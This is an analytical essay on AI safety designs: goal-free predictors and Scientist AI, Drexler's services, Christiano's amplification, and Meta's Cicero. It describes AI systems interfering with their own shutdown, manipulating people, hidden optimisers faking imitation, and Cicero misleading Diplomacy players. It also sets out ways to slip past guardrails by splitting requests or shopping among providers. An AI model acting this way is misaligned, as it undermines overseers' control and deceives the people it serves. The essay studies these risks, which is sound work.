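Some researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion and think that putting a predictor at the core of an agent makes the agent easier to control. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a competition on corrigibility, starts with an ideal predictor, a language model with no goal beyond predicting the next piece of text accurately. Its author compares this model with the five conditions for a shutdown button:

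- It has no reason to prevent a press or to cause one, because it could do either only by distorting a prediction.
- Shutting down is a job for the surrounding program, which can be ordinary software that people switch off.
- It has no reason to build subagents, stoppable or not. If it predicts a plan that includes building some, people have to check that plan like any other.
- It doesn't maximise the programmers' utility function, so it fails the fifth condition. The author sees this as an advantage, because maximisers tend to find solutions that nobody intended.

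This view depends on a distinction between the goals in a text and the goals of the system that produces it. A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without wanting to poison anyone, and a predictor can produce a schemer's plan without having the schemer's goals. Such a predictor has no reason to disguise the scheme in its internal workings, so researchers who examine those workings have a better chance of finding it. An agent trained to get results might have a reason to disguise it.

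The author admits that an ideal predictor could still output a plan that is catastrophic to follow, but thinks this is much less likely to happen by accident. Real training can also make a model less like an ideal predictor. For example, GPT-4's calibration on a test of general knowledge got worse when OpenAI trained it on human feedback. The author proposes instead labelling training texts with separate scores for qualities such as niceness and correctness, so that a user can ask for each one independently. The author's example of a very nice and very incorrect answer is a cheerful explanation that dolphins have no technological civilisation because they can't swim.

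The argument works best when the surrounding program is as simple as the author imagines and doesn't search for the highest-scoring action, but the landlord's program does search. If the landlord might switch it off in May, its list of actions could include changing his password, and the predictor would correctly report that this raises the chance of an empty flat. The program as a whole therefore has a reason to interfere with its shutdown, even though the predictor itself has none.

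Even so, the landlord's program is easier to inspect than an agent trained as a single piece. Anyone can read and change the line of code that states its goal, and can also read the description, the actions and the probabilities. People can also put their own questions to the predictor, such as how likely the tenant is to fall ill without heating, and it has no goal that a distorted answer would serve. Doctors and management consultants work under a similar division of labour, supplying plans for other people's goals. Hudson's method for making agents accept corrections also relies on predictions, in that case predictions of reward.

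These advantages only help people who control the outer agent and take the trouble to look. They also depend on whether a powerful predictor can work without goals. *Automated assistants* considers a predictor that could design a machine from a description of what the machine should do. If it worked very generally, it "would need to be a resourceful agent" that decides how to use its own computing power, so the word "predictor" would be misleading.

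*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different worry, that good planning tools will help dangerous agents once such agents exist. It considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down research on planning tools, so that the first influential maximisers have weaker tools to draw on. This makes sense only if maximisers are coming anyway, and it would make the danger arrive sooner.

### Scientist AI

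The most developed proposal for a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, an AI needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be a dangerous agent. Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence but no goals, and very little ability to act, since its only "action" is to return a probability. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability given the evidence, so a fully trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. It also weighs all plausible theories instead of settling on one. If two theories explain the data equally well, and an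 action is deadly under one and harmless under the other, it should give a 50 per cent chance of death.

Ordinary language models learn what people would say, which includes lies and mistakes. The design therefore separates facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record only that the company said so, and the system has to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

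Bengio and colleagues recognise that a user could build the landlord's loop around their system by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The user might do this without meaning to create an agent. Their main technical defence is to use a second copy of the system as a guardrail. The copy estimates the probability that an answer would cause harm, and the system withholds the answer if that probability is too high. They add that technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties.

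### What the safety proof covers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the predictor a formal safety argument. Training must be "consequence-invariant", which means that it uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a predictor for what its predictions cause. They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

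To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny, because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards this. But they haven't measured either number, so the proof depends on those two arguments.

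The argument about coordination doesn't rule out consistent errors caused by misleading data. If the data suggest that a poison is harmless, the predictor will underestimate the risk in every question about it, even without a hidden goal. The proof doesn't cover this case because it defines safety relative to the best conclusions from the available data, which may be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues prove a safety result about the predictor alone, and they explicitly do not extend it to agents built around the predictor. The result also does not cover misuse, and they leave to future work whether the safety properties carry over when several predictors interact.

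Their own design does contain an outer program, which people can read and audit, and a guardrail. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. This increases the odds about tenfold, so a guardrail set to block any answer that more than doubles the odds would block it.

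A maximiser could try to get the same help in smaller pieces. If each of 100 answers raises the odds of harm by 5 per cent, they all pass the guardrail, but together they raise the odds about 130-fold. Even a guardrail that predicted the whole plan might pass each answer, because withholding any one would make little difference if the maximiser could manage without it. A limit on the total increase over a series of answers, like the running product for quantilisers, would be harder to evade. The maximiser could also put its questions to an unguarded system. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other, partly independent controls, which would reduce that risk if they cover everything the outer agent can do.

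Self-fulfilling predictions cause another difficulty. Suppose the public trusts a predictor's forecast about a bank. If it forecasts a 5 per cent chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5 per cent. If it forecasts 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy can't decide between them. In the 2025 proposal, the predictor could avoid the problem by forecasting for an imagined world in which its answer affects nobody. In the 2026 version, the outer program chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria, mainly safety. That works if people wrote the criteria, but a maximiser that set them itself would publish the 90 per cent forecast if it had bet against the bank.

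### What exists so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers have used the proposed methods for generating theories only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for fairly small networks. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but gives no algorithm for it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI the most holistic safety-by-design framework that its authors know of. It also notes that most safety-by-design approaches depart significantly from how developers train leading models.

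In one study by LawZero, the non-profit developing the design, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, either by blanking out some of that activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families could identify it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used the blanking method in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use such signs to recognise that it is in training. A predictor that could do so might behave differently once in use. The study used ordinary language models, so it doesn't test whether a system trained as Bengio proposes would remain free of goals, or what would happen if someone put it in an agent's loop.

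## Building a capable whole from bounded parts: Drexler's services and Christiano's amplification

The landlord's program was a maximiser because one line of its code picked the action with the highest score. Eric Drexler and Paul Christiano have each proposed a way to get very general abilities from limited AI systems without such a line controlling the whole. Drexler would have people order work from many separate services. Christiano would have a person split a hard question among copies of a model, and then train a new model to imitate the whole group. Both proposals use bounded parts, but a maximiser could still direct those parts or emerge from the way they work together.

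### Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from services, AI systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources. His standard example is a translation system, which takes in one text and returns another. Knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology would help it translate better, perhaps better than any human. But if its developers optimise it only for quality and economy, it will apply that knowledge to translating and nothing else.

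The quantiliser is meant to limit how hard an AI system searches. Drexler sees less need for this, because strong optimisation for a narrow task also narrows the system. A car optimised for racing, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. He adds that the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and that it must penalise resource use and side effects. Such penalties would stop the broomstick from flooding the workshop. An extra bucket added only 0.0005 to its expected utility, so a penalty of 0.001 per bucket would outweigh the gain. But someone has to think of penalising buckets, and the most important penalties may be ones that nobody has listed.

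No single service can do everything, so Drexler gets generality from services that develop new ones. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), the "C" in CAIS, or comprehensive AI services, plays the role of the "G" in AGI. He reasons that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research and development. One service could interpret a customer's request, and others could suggest designs, build a system, test it, and upgrade it after use. Better components would then make better development services, and progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself.

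Self-driving cars already show this separation. Developers can collect data from a fleet, train and test a new version centrally, and send it to the cars, so the cars don't need to improve themselves. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that Drexler had earlier taken a similar view of nanotechnology, advocating precise manufacturing rather than self-replicating machines.

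### A footbridge

Drexler describes how services could share out a job in engineering design. Suppose a town council wants a footbridge over a river:

1. A conversational service discusses the bridge with the council and writes an informal description. Two wheelchairs should be able to pass each other, and small boats should fit underneath.
2. A second service turns the description into a technical specification, with a span of 40 metres, a clearance of 4 metres and a maximum cost of £2 million.
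3. A design service generates candidate bridges, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
4. Other services look for flaws in the best candidates. One of them predicts what people will dislike, and warns that a ramp would cut through a playground.
5. The council chooses from the remaining designs and has the bridge built. Reports on how it performs go to the developers of the next version.

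None of these services has the task of improving itself or maximising a utility function over states of the world. But the third does search hard, so like the landlord's program it tends to favour options with mistaken scores. Suppose it tries 50,000 candidates, and its simulator, which ignores the swaying a crowd can cause, wrongly passes one in 10,000. About five unsound bridges get through, and if they are cheap because they lack stiffening, they will probably top the list. A critic with a separate simulator that catches each of them 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance of catching all five.

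This example also shows the main advantage of Drexler's approach. A second critic of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise that chance to about 95 per cent, and the council could add one without changing the design service. Adding such a check inside a single opaque agent would be much harder.

A service could also manipulate the council. Suppose the best bridge would be worth 10 to the town, but the council would accept it only half the time because it is ugly. A prettier one would be worth 8, and the council would accept it nine times out of ten. If developers train the service to get good results, the first bridge scores 5 and the second 7.2, so the service recommends the second. It would score even higher by exaggerating the merits of the first. Drexler would instead train it on the results to expect *if the council follows the advice*. The bridges then score 10 and 8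 whatever the chance of acceptance, so the service gains nothing by manipulating anybody. But he warns that competition between developers may favour services that tell customers what they want to hear.

### Need the services add up to one agent?

Many people writing about AI risk have assumed that a system of highly capable agents will act as a single agent. Drexler considers the case for this "extraordinarily weak", because a group of utility maximisers need not maximise any utility function. A familiar puzzle about voting illustrates this. Suppose three services rank three sites for the bridge, and the system follows the majority:

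| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the whole system would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible. Drexler adds that a customer can consult a service and its critic separately, which would make no sense if they were one agent. Services that are fixed functions also can't negotiate with each other, so they can't adapt their behaviour to collude.

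But this shows only that services *need not* form a maximiser. If a fourth service makes the final decision and uses the other three for advice, the system chooses whatever the fourth service ranks highest.

Drexler also argues that people will have little reason to put such a service in charge. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can suggest excellent options, and a person can choose between them. He expects people to hand over fast tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading, but senior people to keep their authority over strategy, where there is more time for thought. Gwern argues that human supervisors slow a system down, which is a reason to hand over at least the many decisions between these two extremes.

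### Agents made from services

Drexler accepts that dangerous agents could still arise if AI is developed as services. He says that people could combine services into a fully general agent, that comprehensive services would make this easier, and that somebody will probably do it "unless actively prevented". He also warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He considers agents built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, a particularly difficult problem. He hopes that highly capable services will come first, so that people can use them for security and advice before they have to deal with such agents.

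Critics have asked where this head start would come from. If good services exist, someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. One defender of Drexler's model replied that both services could be bounded. The planner might think for an hour and stop, and the executor might only do the next step. The defender at first concluded that the pair would not tend to seek power. But a time limit doesn't prevent the planner from producing a plan to cure cancer that includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. The defender conceded this, and said that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to either service.

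People can still read the plan before anyone carries it out. But as with Karnofsky's tools, this protects them only as long as someone does read it, and both services would be just as bounded if nobody did.

Ngo thinks services will probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. His main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubts that many tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand an idea while another wrote the essay about it.

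Ngo objects to requiring that people specify an AI system's modules, or at least understand what each one does, because he expects systems that learn their own internal structure to perform better. He does not object to modularity itself, but Drexler's proposal needs each service to have a known task. Without that condition, Ngo says, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

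Combining services for new tasks is difficult, so developers might train an overseer service to do it. Ngo thinks the overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and long training episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. A bounded service seems least likely to stay bounded under these conditions. An overseer that developed its own goals in training could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

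Even without an overseer, a maximiser could use AI services as a customer. Ngo imagines a company in which one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either. The company then has no reason to keep the chief executive, and it may give the combined system an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

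A customer like this could use both input selection and recombination. It might order a map of a town's water supply from one service and a forecast of house prices from another, without telling either what the two were for. Having many providers also makes bypass easier. If each of twenty providers independently refuses a harmful order nine times out of ten, the customer has an 88 per cent chance of finding one that accepts. Drexler values diversity because independent services can check each other's work, but here it helps the customer get around refusals. A shared record of refused orders would reduce the problem if every provider consulted it.

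Drexler has revised some of his expectations since large language models appeared. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He now thinks this considerably weakens his argument that general agents would be more complex to build, and that they may be easier to achieve than he thought. He also accepts that a language model can play the part of a dangerous agent, whether or not that would be rational. He still thinks a single powerful agent would be riskier and harder to build than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones. In his view, the flexibility of language models partly supports this, because developers can easily adapt a general model to a narrow role.

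The change matters to anyone who relies on what a service *can't* do. A translation system that has never learned chemistry can't help anyone make a poison. A general model used as a translator may have that ability, and then only its training and instructions keep it to its task.

### Amplification: two rounds of a small question

Developers often train a model by having people judge its answers, but this fails when the questions are so hard that people can't judge the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones.

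*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) gives a definition of the simplest version. Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which makes M more capable. A human with the improved M can then answer harder questions, so they repeat the process. If Mₙ is the model after n rounds, each round trains

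Mₙ₊₁ to imitate Amp(Mₙ).

Suppose Ana wants the cheapest of eight phone tariffs, A to H, for the way she uses her phone. The starting model, M₀, can compare only two tariffs at a time.

In the first round, a person learns to handle four tariffs by asking M₀ to compare A with B and C with D, and then to compare the cheaper tariff from each pair. Developers collect many such examples, with different tariffs and customers, and train M₁ on them to name the cheapest of four in a single step.

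In the second round, the person asks M₁ for the cheapest of tariffs A to D and the cheapest of E to H, then asks it which of those two is cheaper. This last reply answers Ana's question. The developers train M₂ on such examples so that it can find the cheapest of eight tariffs by itself.

The person asks only three questions in each round, but the number of tariffs doubles, so M₁₀ could handle 2,048. The cheapest tariff would have to win eleven comparisons. If it wins each one 99 per cent of the time and training adds no errors, it wins all eleven about 90 per cent of the time.

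Christiano and colleagues found that iterated amplification can efficiently learn complex behaviour in algorithmic environments. This is useful evidence that the training works. It is weaker evidence that people could split scientific research or political strategy into parts, because algorithmic problems tend to split in known ways, as finding the cheapest tariff does.

### A search that nobody carries out

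Each model learns to give the answer the group would give, with no outside reward to maximise. But the group may itself be carrying out a search. In the comparisons behind M₁₀'s training, no participant compares more than two tariffs, yet the whole procedure finds the best of 2,048.

That is harmless for phone tariffs. But suppose the options are 2,048 plans for winning an election, and each participant is asked which of two plans is more likely to succeed. The same procedure picks the plan most likely to succeed, even if that plan is fraud and each participant has only given an honest answer about two plans. The person could also tell everyone to reject unacceptable plans, but this works only if the participants can recognise them.

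Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general form of this objection in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He adapts the philosopher John Searle's story of the Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. People outside the room receive sensible answers in Chinese, although the man understands none of them. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man can't, which Searle denied. He concludes that the man's values may not affect what the system does. For example, if the man doesn't know that he is ordering dinner, his taste in food has no effect on the order.

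In the same way, a group of good people could carry out the steps of a computer program that none of them understands, and their goodness wouldn't make the program good. Letting them depart from the rules whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when the program was doing harm.

Christiano described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He couldn't see how members who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn some algebra by the evening, would succeed unless they were in effect running a more intelligent program by hand. The program would then understand the calculus, but the members would have no idea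 whether it was using the calculus for good or ill.

Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He wrote that "even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization". But he denied that his argument depended on such a guarantee. He thinks particular optimisation pressures make systems dangerous, not size alone. His plan is to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process.

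On one reading of the proposal, the participants' goodness guarantees only that none of them is trying to sabotage the result. The rest of the safety comes from planning carefully in advance how they should divide the work. Each participant could then be a lookup table that returns a fixed answer to each question. This reading seems the most defensible, but it gives up the idea that safety passes from the parts to the whole. Whoever writes the rules for splitting up questions has to make sure that the sub-questions never add up to a dangerous search, even when the original question is too hard for any one person to answer.

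Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can break hard intellectual work into small pieces that they understand. Christiano suggested settling this with simple tasks on which they would predict different results. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a group of people of slightly below average intelligence, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. He did think a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do "nice things", so part of his objection is to how little time and ability each participant has.

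Yudkowsky also argued that amplification has no outside standard to correct it. A Go program can keep improving because the rules determine who won. A group that amplifies its own judgement can reach only the conclusions its members would reach if they thought for longer. Christiano accepted this, but expects that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers.

### Learning to imitate

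Yudkowsky found imitation the most interesting part of the proposal. Suppose developers reward a model for writing a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can easily test whether the program works, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory to send hidden phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, since it would write only what the programmer would have written.

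But exact imitation is very hard. A person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to imitate a human exactly would need all the human's abilities in addition to its own, and would probably be superintelligent. Developers would then have to trust a very powerful system before they had the method that was supposed to make such systems trustworthy. That system might be a learned optimiser that arose unintentionally in training, and it might imitate people only as long as this served its own goal.

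Yudkowsky works out how hard such a system might be to catch. Suppose a large group exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest imitator could corrupt the result by changing some of a particular billion of them. It replaces each of these with a harmful message with a probability of one in a million, so it sends about 1,000 harmful messages. This lowers the probability it gives each genuine message by only one part in a million, so comparing its predictions with what a real person writes gives developers very weak evidence. A million checks shift the odds against the dishonest imitator by a factor of only about 2.7. Shifting them by a factor of about 1,000 takes seven million checks, each of which requires a person to think for a day, for a total of around 19,000 years of human work.

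Tiny risks add up here as they did over repeated calls to a quantiliser. But Christiano replied that better mathematics could probably reduce the number of checks to a handful for each dishonest predictor. He had become pessimistic for other reasons about this defence, which compares many predictors with each other.

Christiano also agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic, and his approach doesn't depend on it. He wants a more capable overseer to examine the internal workings of each new model and notice when an action serves some hidden purpose. Amplification could provide that overseer, because a person with many copies of a model should be more capable than one copy. In the version described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Amp(M) inspects M at intervals during training. Christiano also wants methods to find the situations in which a model would behave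 worst. He considers both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Some of the safety therefore has to come from inspection, because the people the model imitates and the rules for dividing the work can't provide it. Inspection should be easiest in the early rounds, when the models are weak. But each round relies on the one before, so a hidden optimiser that inspectors miss in round three could help inspect the model in round four.

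### When does a group have goals of its own?

Drexler and Christiano both need a way to tell whether a group of bounded parts has become an agent. Jan Kulveit, a co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (Filan, 2024, *32*, podcast interview), wants a mathematical theory of this. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI model Claude, he calls the whole, such as a company, a superagent and its members, such as departments, subagents. His working test is whether it is useful to treat the group as having beliefs and goals. By that test, a company is usually an agent and a crowd in a shopping centre isn't.

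Kulveit wants the theory to describe both levels with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should allow the levels to have different beliefs and to have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. It should also describe superagents that gain agency at the expense of their subagents. He compares the current state of the subject to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew similar things but had no common mathematics. He thinks the most promising starting point is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs.

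No such theory exists yet, but one reader of Kulveit's conversation proposed a toy model in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player's choice can show intent, because a player who wants the coins to match and believes that the opponent will exploit any predictable choice does best by tossing. But the pair has no collective intent, because for any utility function, tossing both coins gives the average utility of the four possible results, and the players could do at least as well by choosing the best one.

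The toy model shows that a group of agents need not itself be an agent, as the voting example also suggested. But its test for collective intent is too easy to pass. If two strangers each happen to choose heads, their joint choice is the single best one under a utility function that values only two heads, so they count as an agent. The reader who proposed the model called it extremely simplistic, and it would need much more detail to distinguish an ordinary market in AI services from one that had begun to pursue a goal.

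Another reader questioned the whole approach, worrying that AI safety researchers rely too heavily on mathematics, which usually describes only parts of complex systems such as economies. The reader also thought that the human mind is poorly described as a group of agents, an idea more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They likewise expected the first AGIs to have separate components that weren't much like agents.

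The same reader asked if the key question is simply whether the agent at the top has the right goals. Kulveit answered that the superagent need not be the more powerful level. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a superagent made of students but has very little power over them. That is true of a society whose members can leave whenever they like, but a translation service can't leave a customer that maximises shareholder value, and in that case the customer's goals matter more than anything in the service.

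## Cicero: a message writer under a strategic planner

Drexler's services and Christiano's amplification are mostly proposals, while Cicero is a working system. Meta built it in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. Cicero is an agent that tries to win, and its bounded module is a language model that writes the messages. A planner chooses the moves and decides which plans the messages should express. Meta designed the language model to describe those plans truthfully, but Cicero still misled some of the people it played against, and researchers disagree about whether it lied to them. Although Cicero is now a historical system, its two parts are unusually easy to tell apart.

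### The game

Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe just before the First World War. Each turn, players first negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. An attack usually fails if the two sides are equally strong, so players need each other's armies and fleets to support their moves, but their promises to each other aren't binding.

### From plan to message

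Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, call the link between the two parts an "intent". It is a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. In their illustration, Cicero plays Austria:

1. The planner wants to move an army from Vienna to Bohemia, with support from Italy's army in Tyrolia.
2. The dialogue model receives these orders, the state of the board and the conversation so far. It writes to Italy, suggesting that they work together and asking for support into Bohemia.
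3. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.
4. The planner calculates again, and Cicero replies that it has ordered its army in Serbia to support the move into Bulgaria.
5. When the time runs out, Cicero plays its most recent plan.

The dialogue model learned from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in about 40,000 online games. Some of these messages were lies, so Meta labelled each message with the orders its words implied rather than the orders the player really gave. For example, if a player promised to stay out of Belgium and then attacked it, the promise was labelled with orders to stay out. The model therefore learned to write such promises when planning to stay out. If Meta had used the player's real orders, the model would have learned to write them when planning an attack.

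A separate model produced these labels. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the team trained it after removing the 5 per cent of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely someone was to complain afterwards with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The labels matched the content of 97 per cent of the messages in a test set of 194.

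The method worked fairly well. Experts judged that 93 per cent of the dialogue model's drafts were consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version that received no intents. A filter then blocked drafts that made the planned move seem less likely. In a test that included only 20 drafts contradicting the plan, it caught 13.

This applies only to orders for the current turn. The part of the intent that covers later turns comes from a model that imitates people. If Cicero promises to help Germany next year, the promise reflects what a human player might plan, and the planner may not have calculated any such plan. Many messages also have little to do with orders, and an intent made of orders can't determine, for example, whether an apology is sincere. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts messages by tactic, and its categories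 include apologies, compliments and reassurance.

### A planner that stays close to human play

Cicero's planner is not a pure utility maximiser. Meta had found that a program trained only by playing against itself did badly with several human players, because it learned habits that human allies didn't share. The planner therefore predicts that other players will seek a high score but also stay fairly close to what people usually do in their position, given the conversation. For its own move, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

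u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a).

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human player would choose a after the same conversation. The planner compares only about 35 possible actions, chosen mainly for their high τ(a).

The second term gives Cicero a weak reason to keep its word. Suppose it has told England that it will leave the English Channel, and that this message makes leaving 50 times as likely under τ as attacking. Since ln 50 is about 3.9, leaving gets a bonus of 0.003 × 3.9, or about 0.012. The planner will still attack if attacking raises its expected score by more than 1.2 percentage points over leaving. This is a small threshold, given that an average player scores about 14 per cent.

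A quantiliser also starts from a distribution of human actions, but it limits how much it can raise each action's probability. Cicero has no such limit, so its planner always chooses the action it ranks highest, even if only one person in a hundred would choose it.

The planner also estimates future scores from the board and recent moves alone, without using the messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model how its messages affect relationships over a whole game. The calculation therefore includes no separate penalty for breaking a promise, but the planner can't predict that a lie this year would set up an attack next year.

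The planner makes the system safer in one respect. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which a model that only imitates people, playing England, would probably send an army to Norway. When Russia thanks it for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, the model gives that move a probability of 85 per cent, even though there was no such agreement. This is presumably because people usually send such thanks after a real agreement. The planner removes this weakness by checking the move's value to England.

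### The league

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 different people, who didn't know which games included an AI until Meta told them afterwards.

Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent. The other six players must therefore average (100 − 25.8) / 6, or about 12.4 per cent. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times an equal share, which is 14.3 per cent.

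Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Meta also reports that it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and the published table of scores confirms this, with Cicero fourth out of 46. The league's short negotiations may have helped, as Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure made people less likely to notice its mistakes.

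### True when sent

The planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, so a plan can change several times within one turn. Suppose that in the first minute, leaving the Channel is worth 0.20 to Cicero and attacking England is worth 0.19. Cicero truthfully tells England that it will leave. In the fourth minute, Germany offers to join the attack, which is now worth 0.23. The gain of 0.03 over leaving is larger than the 0.012 bonus for keeping its word, so Cicero attacks. Each message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but England has left its coast undefended because Cicero said it would leave.

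Cicero could send England a correction, but one of its filters makes this unlikely. When the choice of message matters enough, the filter takes eight drafts, predicts how the recipient would react to each, and discards the three that would be worst for Cicero's planned move. A warning about the attack would probably be among those discarded. Meta added the filter to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to enemies, which is reasonable in a game like this, but it also makes Cicero less likely to withdraw an old promise it no longer plans to keep.

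The planner can also mislead people by choosing what the dialogue model tells them. Each intent includes orders for the recipient, and the planner picks the ones that are best for Cicero from those the recipient might plausibly follow. The dialogue model might then write, accurately, that Cicero will support England's fleet into Norway, but not mention that this leaves London open. This is input selection, because the outer agent chooses a plan whose description will be useful and the dialogue model describes it. Changing the plan afterwards is closer to bypass, since it makes the dialogue model's accuracy irrelevant to what happens on the board.

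The need for speed created another difficulty. In the league games, a separate machine handled the conversation with each opponent, and only messages from that opponent could interrupt it. Brown and colleagues accept that each machine's messages could therefore be slightly out of date about the other conversations. For example, the machine writing to England might not yet have taken account of Germany's latest offer.

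### Did Cicero plan to deceive?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their method made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its planned moves but "does not intentionally lie". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further, reporting that Cicero's creators had removed its ability to lie.

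Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promises England that it will defend the North Sea if anyone invades. Once England believes this, Cicero tells Germany that they are ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero allied with England only after planning the betrayal with Germany.

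The paper's other examples include a broken agreement to keep an area free of troops, and a message Cicero sent after going offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner probably had little to do with this false claim, since it supplies only orders. The dialogue model was more likely imitating the excuses that people make. This is a failure of the dialogue model by itself, whereas the North Sea case depends on how the dialogue model and the planner work together.

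*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on LessWrong, goes through the North Sea messages one at a time. It accepts that each message could have been accurate when Cicero sent it, with the plan changing afterwards. But it calls this an absurd way to think about deception, and instead asks whether the messages and moves together look deceptive and harm another player. It also criticises Park and colleagues for requiring an honest player to keep every promise, since someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a job in another town may fairly back out if they tell the other person promptly.

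The essay seems right on both points, and Cicero failed the requirement to tell the other person. In its last message to Germany, Cicero referred to England's belief that it had French support. By then, the old promise was helping the attack, and Cicero did not correct England's belief. It is harder to establish whether the promise was already false when Cicero made it. Park and colleagues argue from the order of the messages, which would be strong evidence about a person, who remembers an earlier plan. But Cicero's planner started a new calculation each time, with the earlier conversation as one of its inputs. Settling the question would require knowing which intent produced the promise.

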